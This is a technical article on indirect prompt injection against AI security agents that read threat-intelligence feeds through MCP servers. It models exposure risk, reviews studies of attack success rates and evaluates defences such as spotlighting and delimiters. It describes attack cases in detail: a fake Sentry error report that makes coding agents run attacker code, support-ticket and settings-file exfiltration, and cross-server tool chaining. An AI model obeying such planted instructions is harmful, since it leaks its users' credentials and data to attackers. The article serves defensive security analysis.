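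A tool server can help by merging near-identical reports and counting original publishers instead of how often a report appears. That deals with honest copying, but an attacker can have a language model reword the same lie for several accounts. Shafee and colleagues generated ten paraphrases of each of their 11,074 real tweets, and the specialised classifier accepted 88% of the paraphrases. They warn that a fact-checker looking for exact matches would miss such rewording. Counting accounts doesn't solve the problem if an attacker can open as many as they like.

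### What models do with conflicting reports

Suppose the agent does find reports that disagree. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general models such as GPT-5, along with models specialised in security, on benchmarks and real threat data. They sorted the failures into three broad types:

- The model mistakes a coincidence for a connection. For example, it assumes that attackers used every vulnerability mentioned in the same bulletin.
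- Sources contradict one another and the model handles the conflict badly.
- The model applies old patterns to a new threat.

Contradictions were the most common cause of failure for general models and affected 35.9% of cases. For the security models, new threats caused slightly more failures than contradictions did.

The researchers then tried several remedies. They made the system retrieve reports from several publishers, remove near-duplicates and group the rest by the version of events they supported. They also told the model to describe any disagreement between the reports, and either to justify its choice or to say what further evidence it needed. The table shows three kinds of failure, as a share of all cases, before and after the full set of remedies.

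| Failure | General models, before | General models, after | Security models, before | Security models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25.44% | 4.15% | 18.77% | 3.45% |
| Outdated against recent evidence | 17.53% | 2.55% | 9.66% | 1.55% |
| Too much weight on a few sources | 7.73% | 1.85% | 4.69% | 0.95% |

Most of the improvement on conflicting reports came from changing what the model read. For general models, the retrieval changes alone reduced the failure rate on these reports to 6.82%, while the extra instructions alone reduced it only to 14.56%.

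These are large gains, but the conflicts came from existing material, in which honest sources often disagree because they tested different things or wrote at different times. The models did worse when somebody might have been trying to mislead them. When rating sources for reliability, the best general model ranked a reliable source above an unreliable one about 91% of the time. The best F1 score for spotting false flags, which are clues attackers plant to shift blame to someone else, was only 0.68 before any remedies.

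Meng and colleagues also require support from more than one source before a model states a claim with high confidence. That rule would help against the lone blog post about the update domain, because the model would have to report its claim as unconfirmed. But if the attacker had placed reworded versions with several publishers, the reports would agree and the rule would let the model state the false claim with high confidence.

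## How exposure grows with the number of feeds

Comparing several feeds can help an agent notice a false report, but each extra feed is another place where an attacker can leave text. The risk each feed adds depends mostly on who can write to it. This is true whether the feeds come through one tool server or several.

### The chance of at least one success

Let pᵢ be the chance that the answer from feed i contains an injection, and qᵢ the chance that the model obeys the injection if it is there. The feed then leads to a successful attack with probability pᵢqᵢ. If the feeds are independent, the chance that none of them does so is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢqᵢ), so the chance of at least one success among n feeds is

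1 − (1 − p₁q₁) × (1 − p₂q₂) × … × (1 − pₙqₙ)

If every feed has the same p and q, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

The table shows the results for p = 1% and q = 10%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for real feeds.

| Feeds read | Chance of meeting an injection | Chance of obeying one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 14 (as in the example server) | 13.1% | 1.4% |
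| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

When pq is small, the chance of obeying an injection is roughly n × pq, so doubling the number of feeds or the number of lookups roughly doubles the risk. An agent that consulted 14 such feeds 50 times each would read 700 answers and have about a 50% chance of obeying at least one injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) offers some evidence on q. It describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. If q is in that range, with 14 feeds and p still at 1%, the agent has a 0.07% to 1.2% chance of obeying an injection. Attackers could see the agent's whole conversation, which helped them, and newer models are harder to fool. The 0.1% single-attempt rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in September would give a chance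 of about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000.

### When the feeds aren't independent

Feeds copy each other and a single model reads them all, so the independence assumption is wrong. Without it, the chance of at least one success is still between the largest single pᵢqᵢ and the sum of them all. For 14 feeds at 0.1% each, that range is 0.1% to 1.4%. Assuming independence gives about 1.39%, almost the top of the range.

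If all 14 feeds copied one source, they would contain the same injections, and an agent reading all of them would be no more likely to encounter one than an agent reading only the source. But copying can raise p for a feed that outsiders can't write to, if that feed takes text from one they can write to.

The model's responses aren't independent either, because a model that ignores a piece of text in one feed will probably ignore the same text in another. This hardly matters when injections are rare. If the model reacted the same way to every injection in a lookup, the 1.4% in the table would fall only to 1.3%. But if half of all answers contained an injection, the chance of the model obeying at least one across 14 answers would be 51% if its responses were independent and only 10% if they were fully dependent.

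Planted text also stays in the feed and comes back each time somebody looks up the same address. Suppose an agent makes 100 lookups in one feed at p = 1%. If they are for 100 unrelated addresses, it will probably see no more than two injections. If they are all for one address, there is a 99% chance that it sees none and a 1% chance that it sees the same one 100 times. The average number is the same, but in the second case an attacker who succeeds may do so repeatedly. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so an injection that fails on one lookup may work on a later one.

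### Where in a run the injection appears

The formula assumes that the agent reads every feed, but agents often stop once they have an answer. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how much this matters. The experiment used 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi put an injection in one of the first five tool results and counted a success if the agent then used a tool on the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small.

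| Position of the injection | Runs in which the agent reached it | Runs in which it then obeyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second result | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third result | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| Fourth result | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth result | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that an agent reaches the injection multiplied by the chance that it then obeys it. The rate fell between the first and second positions mostly because 13 of the 20 agents finished before they reached the injection. No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so the zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence about longer investigations.

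Agents that reached a later injection also seemed less likely to obey it, doing so in 2 of 7 runs, compared with 12 of 18 for earlier injections. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may keep the model on its task, but the difference could easily be chance. The 60% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. In five combinations of task and position, a software bug kept the injection from reaching the agent, but the table counts these as runs in which the agent stopped too early.

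Rashidi also estimates how often the attack would succeed if every tool result contained the injection. In 15 of the 20 tasks, the injection had worked in at least one position, which suggests a success rate of about 75%. The formula that assumes independence gives a similar figure, 71%, for the first three positions, but nobody ran the agent with all the results poisoned at once.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection in the same experiment. With the injection in the first result, it resisted in 11 of the 20 runs. It made no tool call in the other 9, which kept it safe from injected results but meant it couldn't look anything up.

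The experiment suggests that the feed an agent consults first adds more risk than one it consults only when the others are inconclusive. This difference disappears when one call returns several feeds together, a case the next section covers.

### The claim that risk compounds with each server

*Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (Yosef, 2025), a widely quoted study for the security company Pynt, appears to measure directly how risk grows as servers are combined. Yosef checked whether popular MCP setups accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or scraped web pages, and whether they had a sensitive capability, such as running code or changing files. He found that 13% accepted untrusted input, 72% had a sensitive capability and 9% had both, which he classed as high risk. Pynt put the risk at 36% for two servers together and 92% for ten.

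The public summaries don't explain how Yosef got from 9% to 92%. Pynt refers readers to the full report for its methodology, and *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, notes that he didn't disclose the formula. The table compares the published figures with two calculations that assume a team picks its servers at random.

| Servers | Published risk | At least one high-risk server | At least one server with untrusted input |
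|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 24% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

The middle calculation is too strict, because untrusted text from one server can lead the agent to misuse a tool from another. The last column allows for any such combination. It is an upper limit, since such an attack needs untrusted input from somewhere. Yet every published figure for two or more servers exceeds it, so the 13% and 9% shares can't produce the published curve by random selection. Yosef may have used combinations that people actually install, or a broader definition of risk.

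The figures for three, five and ten servers fit a 22% risk per server almost exactly, but the figure for two doesn't, since a 22% risk would give 39%. Adding 13% and 9% also gives 22%, but that sum counts the high-risk servers twice, and the match may be a coincidence.

Whatever the formula was, the result describes how many setups could be exploited. It doesn't account for how likely an attacker is to plant text or how likely the model is to obey it. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that ten servers create "a 92% probability of exploitation", and Pynt encouraged that reading by calling the 9% an "exploitation risk".

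The point about combinations still holds. In one case Pynt describes, an email passed through one server and made the agent run code through another. However, counting servers this way is less useful for threat intelligence, because an agent with no sensitive capability can still give an analyst a false verdict.

### How common injections are on the web

To predict exposure with the formula, a team needs a realistic value for p. The best available measurement is for web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The URLs came from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers then grouped and manually reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or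 about eight affected pages per million.

If each of 14 feeds had the measured rate, an agent would encounter an injection in about 1 in 9,000 lookups, over a thousand times less often than at p = 1%. The measured rate is a lower bound because the search missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images.

Few of these injections were serious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of the injections in their full dataset, which also drew on two internet-scanning services, were meant to disrupt the AI system, typically through requests for random or meaningless output. Many others were instructions not to reuse a site's content or attempts to expose automated visitors. Only 13 of 15,387 were attempts to obtain secrets.

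When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, small models followed the injections 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers, so a server that flattens its records this way may raise q.

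Google searched Common Crawl too, and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the malicious examples were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google expects their number and sophistication to grow. Even if the rate for all injections rose by 32% every three months, it would take more than six years to get from eight per million to 1%.

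Reports from security companies show what some attackers want but not how common they are. In Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, 28.6% of the injections the company detected were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past automated content moderation. The most relevant case for security teams was a scam advertisement with hidden text saying that a compliance team had already approved it. The page contained 24 attempts to deliver that message, but they all came from one attacker with one aim, so counting them as 24 independent attacks would be misleading.

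The companies' reports can't be added up because they overlap. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a blog post by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live websites with injections. Unit 42 also lists one of them, which tells AI agents to send the site's owner $5,000 through PayPal.

### Why web rates don't carry over to feeds

The rate of eight per million applies to pages in a large general archive, but analysts look up addresses because something suspicious has happened. Many of those addresses belong to criminals, who have a reason to influence the result and can trigger the lookup themselves. p could therefore be much higher for a security agent than for an agent that reads random web pages.

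Other differences between websites and feeds point the opposite way. Site owners placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, where nobody else has to approve the text. A feed may have reviewers, short fields or no free text. Only 1.8% of the injections came from users' comments and posts, the closest equivalent to a comment in a feed, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts.

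Injections also cluster, which web-wide averages don't show. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages from two hosts. Many injections also stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. An agent's exposure therefore depends heavily on which sites or contributors it reads.

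Searching the feeds for the same phrases would produce many false matches. Google found that most simple phrase matches on the web were harmless material, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Sewani notes that threat-intelligence reports quote the same phrases, so false matches would probably be more common in security feeds.

Data on feeds is scarce, but Khodayari and colleagues also searched Shodan, one of the example server's sources, and found 541 injections from 155 hosts. They retrieved only records that matched their search phrases, so their results don't show how common injections are, and most of the injections in their study seem aimed at scrapers rather than security teams. But such text already exists in data that security agents use. The example server would probably keep most of it out, since it doesn't seem to return full banners.

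A team could estimate p for its own feeds by saving a random sample of answers and checking them by hand. If it found no injections in 300 independent answers, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 answers with no injections. The estimate would cover only background injections, not an attacker who later started targeting the team.

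### The number of feeds or the weakest one

Seven of the example server's 14 sources are lists of addresses, which leave almost no room for an instruction. Giving them the same p as a feed full of comments makes the number of feeds look more important than it is. Suppose instead that one feed accepts unreviewed prose and has p = 5%, while each of the other thirteen has p = 0.01%. These numbers are also illustrative.

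| Feeds the agent reads | Chance of meeting an injection |
|---|---|
| All fourteen | 5.1% |
| Only the exposed feed | 5.0% |
| Only the other thirteen | 0.13% |

Dropping thirteen feeds barely changes the risk, while dropping the exposed one removes nearly all of it.

Reading more safe feeds does not reduce the risk from an attacker who chooses where to write. If the criminal publishes a description of 192.0.2.102 in OTX and the agent retrieves it, p is 1 for that lookup, and the attack's chance of success is q. Willison similarly argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is nearly worthless, because an attacker will look for the 1% that get through.

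Reading more feeds could lower q if the honest answers drew the model's attention away from the planted one. A team shouldn't count on this, because *ObliInjection* (2025) presents an attack for cases where the attacker controls only some of the sources and doesn't know the order in which the model will read them. The method searches for text that is likely to work in any order.

The weakest feed therefore matters more than the number of feeds, which matters mainly when several feeds are about equally exposed or when a team adds feeds without checking them. If one feed in ten accepted unreviewed prose, a team that picked 14 at random would have a 77% chance of including at least one of them. Checking who can write to each feed and removing free-text fields the agent doesn't need would usually reduce the risk of injection more than cutting the number of address lists, though these steps would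 do much less about false data.

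## What changes when many feeds share one server

Suppose two security teams give their agents the same 14 feeds. One team connects a separate tool server for each feed, and the other connects a single aggregating server. The same outsiders can write to the same fields in both setups, so if the servers pass on the same text, both agents are equally likely to encounter an injection. Any difference in risk must come from pooling the feeds.

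The argument against pooling rests on four claims:

- A user approves a server, not the many people whose words it passes on.
- Merging several sources into one result can erase the record of who wrote what.
- One program holds every access key, stores every cached answer and receives every update.
- One server may be able to read outside text, reach private data and send data out, which is everything an attacker needs for a theft.

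Each claim is true of some servers, but it counts against pooling only if separate servers would do better.

### Approving a server without knowing its authors

To connect the example server, an operator adds one entry to the host's settings file. That entry covers all the sources, and the host never asks about each one. If the host asks an analyst to approve a call, it shows the tool's name and inputs. A call to a separate OTX server would show where the answer was coming from, but a call to *check_ip_reputation* shows the address and not the sources. Many users don't see these details because they let their agent run every call automatically. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users do this.

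Users can misplace their trust even when a server has only one source. Sentry is a popular service that collects reports of errors in running software. Developers put a Sentry key in the public code of their websites so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone who copies the key can also submit reports, though they can't use it to read them.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026), published two months before the company's GhostJacking demonstration, describes an attack that exploits this. An attacker submits a fake error report to Sentry with a made-up fix, laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the fix as genuine guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. The code can then reach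 the developer's access keys for their company's other systems.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of tests on popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Instructions to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent it. The size of the tests is unclear, because Tenet says more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled testing, while SiliconANGLE (2026) describes tests in more than 100 enterprise environments. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept a fake report, but the attack works only if they also have an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands.

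Tenet sells security for AI agents and launched publicly about a week after the post, so it has an interest in the post's conclusion that such attacks can now be caught only inside the running agent. An ordinary sandbox, or a rule that a human must approve any downloaded code, could also have stopped this attack.

The Hacker News (2026) quotes Tenet's researchers, who say the flaw comes from how two parts of Sentry work together. The service accepts reports from anyone with the key, and the MCP server returns them to agents as trusted output. Tenet told Sentry about the flaw on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the cause. It added a filter for one string, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the report. Real and fake reports both arrive from strangers' browsers and may look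 identical, which supports Sentry's view, but its server could still label the fields that strangers fill in.

Sentry's server relays a single service, so the case shows that a team can trust the wrong people without pooling feeds. A separate server for OTX would also let in text from more than 100,000 participants. But pooling gives a team less control over which feeds it accepts, because a team with separate servers can leave OTX out.

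The example server preserves some of that choice. An operator can leave out any of the four services that need a key, and those four have the most room for text written by outsiders. The larger server that marc-shade built later offers less control. One of its tools returns news from 119 feeds in 24 categories. Anyone who approves a call to that tool accepts all of those feeds, and few teams could vet that many publishers.

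### What merging does to provenance

When a host calls a tool, the host's code records which server returned the result. A team with 14 separate servers, one per feed, therefore always knows which feed a result came from, and nothing an outsider writes in the feed can change that record. If one server aggregates the feeds, the host can record only that this server returned the result, and identifying the feed depends on what the server's developer includes in the result.

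An analyst who sees only the overall threat level from *check_ip_reputation* can't tell whether it reflects the verdicts of dozens of security companies or a few reports from strangers. But reducing the feeds to a threat level also blocks injected text, because a threat level can't contain an instruction. False reports can still change the level, and the analyst can't see the reports behind it to check them.

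The server's letter grades restore only part of what merging hides, because AbuseIPDB gets a B no matter who filed the report. The grading scheme marc-shade uses also rates the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6, and a server could in principle use that scale to mark down a report from an unknown account. But marc-shade doesn't list who filed a report among the factors in the confidence score, which are the source's grade, the number of sources that agree, the age of the information, the available context and whether the threat is targeted or widespread.

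Counting sources that agree can also backfire when open lists copy one another, because a false entry could gain credibility with each copy.

The server's tamper-evident log doesn't solve the problem either. In marc-shade's example, an entry lists the Feodo Tracker feed as the "actor" and a confidence of 85. The program calling the logging tool supplies both values, and if that program is an agent, the model chooses them. A model following an injected instruction could name CISA as the source of an address that came from an anonymous comment, and the log would preserve the false entry.

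Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined connections between systems more generally. They turned the specifications of MCP and four other agent protocols into mathematical models, then used a model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of steps for one that breaks a security rule. They limited each search to 12 operations. For a chain in which one MCP server passes on another's output, they checked seven rules and found ways to break five. They conclude that chaining servers "collapses provenance, trust, and credential boundaries" and that no protocol makes anyone responsible for the connection between systems.

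These results show that the standard permits such failures, but they don't measure how often the failures happen. A model of MCP without chaining also failed seven of its nine checks. The two sets of rules differ, so the numbers can't show whether chaining makes matters worse overall. The example server collects its feeds from ordinary web services, not from other MCP servers, but combining them creates the same weakness because the standard doesn't require text to be labeled with its contributor's name.

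The same study found that MCP's official software kit gives developers little help. The standard says that servers must sanitise tool outputs, but all five injections the researchers tested passed through the kit unchanged. They used a version from before the July 2026 revision of the standard. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. If so, whether a merged result names its sources depends even more on the developer.

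The clearest advantage of separate servers is that they show which feed supplied the data, but separation alone doesn't show who contributed it to that feed. For example, a server that returned only AbuseIPDB data could still omit the name of the person who filed a report.

### One program with every key, cache and update

The example server reads up to four access keys from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. All the code in the program can read them, so one malicious library could steal them all. A thief could use up the team's lookup allowance. AbuseIPDB and OTX also take submissions, so the thief might be able to publish false reports in the team's name.

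To steal the keys, an attacker who plants a comment needs another tool on the same host that can read files. The model receives only what tools return, and marc-shade lists no tool that returns the keys. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks for recent posts about a conference, and one post contains an instruction to run a "routine diagnostic". The agent reads the host's settings file, which contains access keys, and emails it to the attacker. Splitting the feeds among 14 servers wouldn't help if the same settings file contained all their keys.

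Sharing a cache also makes little difference when the feeds are the same. The example server stores answers for a limited time and returns them when somebody repeats a lookup, but a separate server for the same feed could store the same planted text for just as long.

A shared search index is a bigger problem. marc-shade's larger server keeps its data in one database, which a single tool searches by meaning. A question about a malware campaign could therefore return a passage from a minor news feed that nobody would have consulted on the subject. An attacker who can write to the weakest feed could add text about whatever the analysts are investigating and wait for a search to return it. With separate servers, the agent would have to choose that feed before it could retrieve the text.

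Pooling reduces some of the risk from updates. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a compromised update. A team that relies on one developer has a 1% chance per year of receiving one, while a team that relies on 14 has a chance of about 13%. Any of those 14 servers could put an injection into the agent's context.

Teams usually check a report by comparing it with other feeds. If an attacker controls a single-feed server, the other 13 feeds may contradict the false one, but an attacker who controls the aggregating server can falsify all 14 and make them agree. A team that pools its feeds is less likely to receive a bad update but will find it harder to notice one.

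### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read untrusted text, reach private data and communicate with the outside world. An attacker who plants text where such an agent will read it can tell the agent to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft.

A single server can supply all three. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, discusses a demonstration attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, whose software tracks projects and support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains an injection. When an employee later uses an agent to handle the ticket, the agent acts with the employee's permissions and can copy internal data into a reply that the outsider can read. Willison considers any server with this combination insecure by design. He recommends blocking the route by which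 data can leave, in this case by requiring human confirmation before the server posts any reply that an attacker might see.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same three capabilities in 1,360 MCP servers, which they collected from two public directories and an open-source list. A language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools and marked 5,666 as potentially risky. The researchers then ran those tools in a real host and confirmed 1,062 of them.

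| Capability | Tools | Servers | Security and monitoring servers (57 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside text | 487 | 128 | 4 |
| Reaching private data | 406 | 155 | 5 |
| Sending data out | 190 | 96 | 3 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 | Not given |
| All three | 2 | 2 | Not given |

Only two servers had all three capabilities, so the combination seems rare within a single server, but the count is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't readily obtain, and servers for private business accounts are especially likely to need them. The classification also seems narrow. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a Gmail server's mail-reading tool as a source of outside text and its mail-sending tool to send data out. A mailbox also holds private data, so that server appears to have all three capabilities. The published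 breakdown of the 370 servers also has a small counting error, as it adds up to 368.

The example server does not have the full trifecta. It reads outside text, including government advisories and, with a key, OTX pulses. It holds little private data of its own, but it can log in to other organisations' servers and fetch restricted intelligence over TAXII, a protocol for exchanging threat data. The agent can also pass scan results from the team's own network to one of the server's tools, which checks them.

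The server seems to have no tool for sending any of this out. Its TAXII code can publish as well as fetch, but the only TAXII tool marc-shade lists is for fetching. A later version could add a publishing tool, so a team should check the list after every update. The team should also check whether the fetching tool lets the agent choose which server to contact. If it does, an injection could make the agent contact the attacker's server and put data in the request.

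The server also has a tool for the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how widely people may share intelligence. In marc-shade's example, the caller asks whether material with a red label may go to a wider community, and the tool returns a refusal and a warning. This helps a careful agent, but an agent under an attacker's influence could supply a milder label or skip the check.

The missing capabilities may come from other servers. marc-shade presents the example server as part of an autonomous system that runs around the clock. Its companion servers provide long-term memory, task queues, task distribution across machines and communication between AI systems. Someone could check each server separately, find them all acceptable, and still end up with an agent that has the trifecta.

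### Separate servers still share one context

The strongest objection to the case against pooling is that the host puts the results of all its servers into one context, so an injection from one server can make the agent use another server's tools. Zheng and colleagues take their main example from research by Snyk. An agent uses one server to fetch a web page with a hidden instruction, uses a second server to read a local file, and then uses the first server again to send the file's contents to the attacker. Neither server has the full trifecta on its own. The first server's fetching tool can also send data out, because a request for a web page can carry data in the address.

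Zhao and colleagues tested ten such combinations in the coding program Cursor, with automatic approval switched on. The user asked the agent to fetch outside content with one tool, and that content contained instructions to collect private data with a second tool and send it out with a third. In nine combinations, the three tools came from different servers. These attacks succeeded in 33 of 90 attempts, ranging from none to eight in ten for individual combinations. In the tenth combination, all three tools came from one Microsoft 365 server, and the attack succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but the results give no sign that an attack within one server is easier.

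How closely the tools were related seemed to matter more. The combination in which attacks failed every time involved a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks work better when the tools have related functions. A security team's tools are usually closely related, whether they come from one server or several.

The choice of model also made a large difference. In a further test with five host programs and three styles of injection, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Injections succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60 attempts and against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75.

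Despite the perfect scores, Tenet later reported its 85% success rate against products that included Claude Code and Codex. The results probably differ partly because Zhao and colleagues' injections asked for something unrelated to the user's request, while Tenet's fake fix looked like the help the developer had asked for. A planted note in a threat-intelligence feed could look like help in the same way.

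Separate servers still put their results into the same context, so the trifecta is a reason to check the whole agent. It counts against pooling only when the pooled server adds a capability the agent wouldn't otherwise have. The claim about keys, caches and updates is only partly right, for the reasons above. The claims about approval and provenance are stronger, although a developer can largely address both by letting operators switch off individual feeds and by naming the source of every field in a result.

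Pooling can make defence easier, because one developer can remove the comments from every feed in one place. With 14 servers, the team would depend on 14 developers to do this. But a team can get the same benefit with a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and all its servers. PolicyLayer, which sells one, recommends limiting marc-shade's larger server to 30 generated reports per hour and 60 trend checks per minute. Such limits can stop an agent stuck in a loop, but an injection may need only one call. Sentry also had one place to filter, and used it to block one string. A central filter helps only if it deals with the text that outsiders write, and a mistake in it exposes every feed.

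Another argument for pooling is that a server that only reads data can do little on its own, and PolicyLayer counts 110 of the larger server's 113 tools as read-only. Read-only access still carries the risk of a false verdict, but 14 separate read-only servers would carry the same risk.

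## Marking and filtering tool output before the model reads it

Some text written by outsiders will reach the agent however a team arranges its servers, because analysts need the comments and descriptions in the feeds. Developers can wrap or filter that text before the model reads it. Wrapping marks tool output as untrusted data, using delimiters, labels or encoding. Filtering removes or blocks text that looks like an attack. Both can make injections less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore injected instructions.

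### One report before and after wrapping

Suppose an administrator has honestly reported 192.0.2.102 to a community feed for trying passwords over SSH, a common way to log in to a machine remotely. A tool server might return everything it knows as one line of text:

```
192.0.2.102: 40 failed SSH logins between 02:10 and 02:25 UTC,
blocked by our firewall. Member 4821, Example Feed, unreviewed.
```

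Nothing in this line separates the administrator's words from the server's. If the administrator had ended the comment with "Confirmed by CISA", the model would have no way of knowing who added that. A wrapped version keeps the parts separate:

```
{
  "indicator": "192.0.2.102",
  "source": "Example Feed",
  "author": "member 4821",
  "trust": "untrusted: unreviewed community report",
  "comment": "[begin 7c1e90b4a2d3] 40 failed SSH logins between
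     02:10 and 02:25 UTC, blocked by our firewall. [end 7c1e90b4a2d3]"
}
```

The server's code fills in the source, author and trust label from its own records, and the administrator's words appear only in the comment. The author field holds an account number because a display name would give outsiders another place to insert text. The operator's instructions also need to tell the model that anything between the two markers is data from an outsider and never a command.

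The label may also help a little against false reports, since the model can attribute a claim to an unreviewed member instead of presenting it as fact. But a planted comment would get the same label as this honest one.

### Delimiters, marked words and encoding

Microsoft researchers gave this family of techniques the name "spotlighting". Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions, each of which changes the text and explains the change in the operator's instructions:

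- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text, as in the example above.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the comment reads "40^failed^SSH^logins".
- Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as base64, which represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. The model has to decode it to read it.

In a test on 1,000 synthetic documents, each document contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack's success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. The results are weak evidence about an agent deployed today, because they come from 2023 models and a very simple attack.

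Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters, because an attacker who learns the marker can close it early and write outside it. A random marker fixes that problem. The defence tested in *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work in a command-line terminal, draws twelve random hexadecimal characters for each trial. That gives about 281 trillion possible markers, too many for an attacker to realistically guess the right one. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark built from ordinary agent tasks, also uses a new marker for each run, so text written before the run can't contain it.

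Datamarking adds no marks to an attack written without spaces, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting them at random positions instead. Google tried a version that inserts a mark every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If so, much of the benefit comes from garbling familiar attack phrases rather than showing the model where the text came from, and the marks may help less against a calm note that an address belongs to a research scanner, which contains no such phrase.

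Marks inside words also make threat indicators, such as file hashes, harder to use. A common type of hash has 64 characters, so a mark every eight characters would cut it into eight pieces. The agent would have to reassemble the hash before looking it up, and one wrong character would make it a different hash. A server can avoid this by keeping indicators in their own fields, checking them with code and marking only the prose.

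Encoding worked best in Microsoft's tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first. GPT-4 mostly handled the decoding, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. If the server uses a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can write gibberish that the encoding turns into a readable instruction. Base64 avoids this, but it makes the text a third longer and hides it from any phrase filter that runs later and from an analyst reading the log.

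Newer tests of delimiters are less encouraging. The table shows results from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5%; 61.9% | 22.2%; 49.5% | 29.8%; 83.5% |
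| Delimiters | 23.3%; 70.1% | 13.2%; 50.5% | 25.1%; 80.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 14.8%; 69.1% | 11.8%; 54.6% | 16.9%; 77.3% |
| Small model that detects injections | 4.1%; 39.2% | 5.3%; 34.0% | 6.3%; 37.1% |

*AgentShield* (2026) reports that delimiters lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.3, made no difference on DeepSeek-V3 and raised the rate by 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. Tags did somewhat better in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment.

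Repeating the user's request, which leaves the tool output unchanged, worked better than delimiters on all three models in the table and interfered little with ordinary work. The repetition reminds the model of its real task just before the model chooses its next action. It probably helps less when the injection fits the task, for example when an analyst asks whether an alert matters and the injected instruction is to close it.

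### Escaping, length limits and phrase filters

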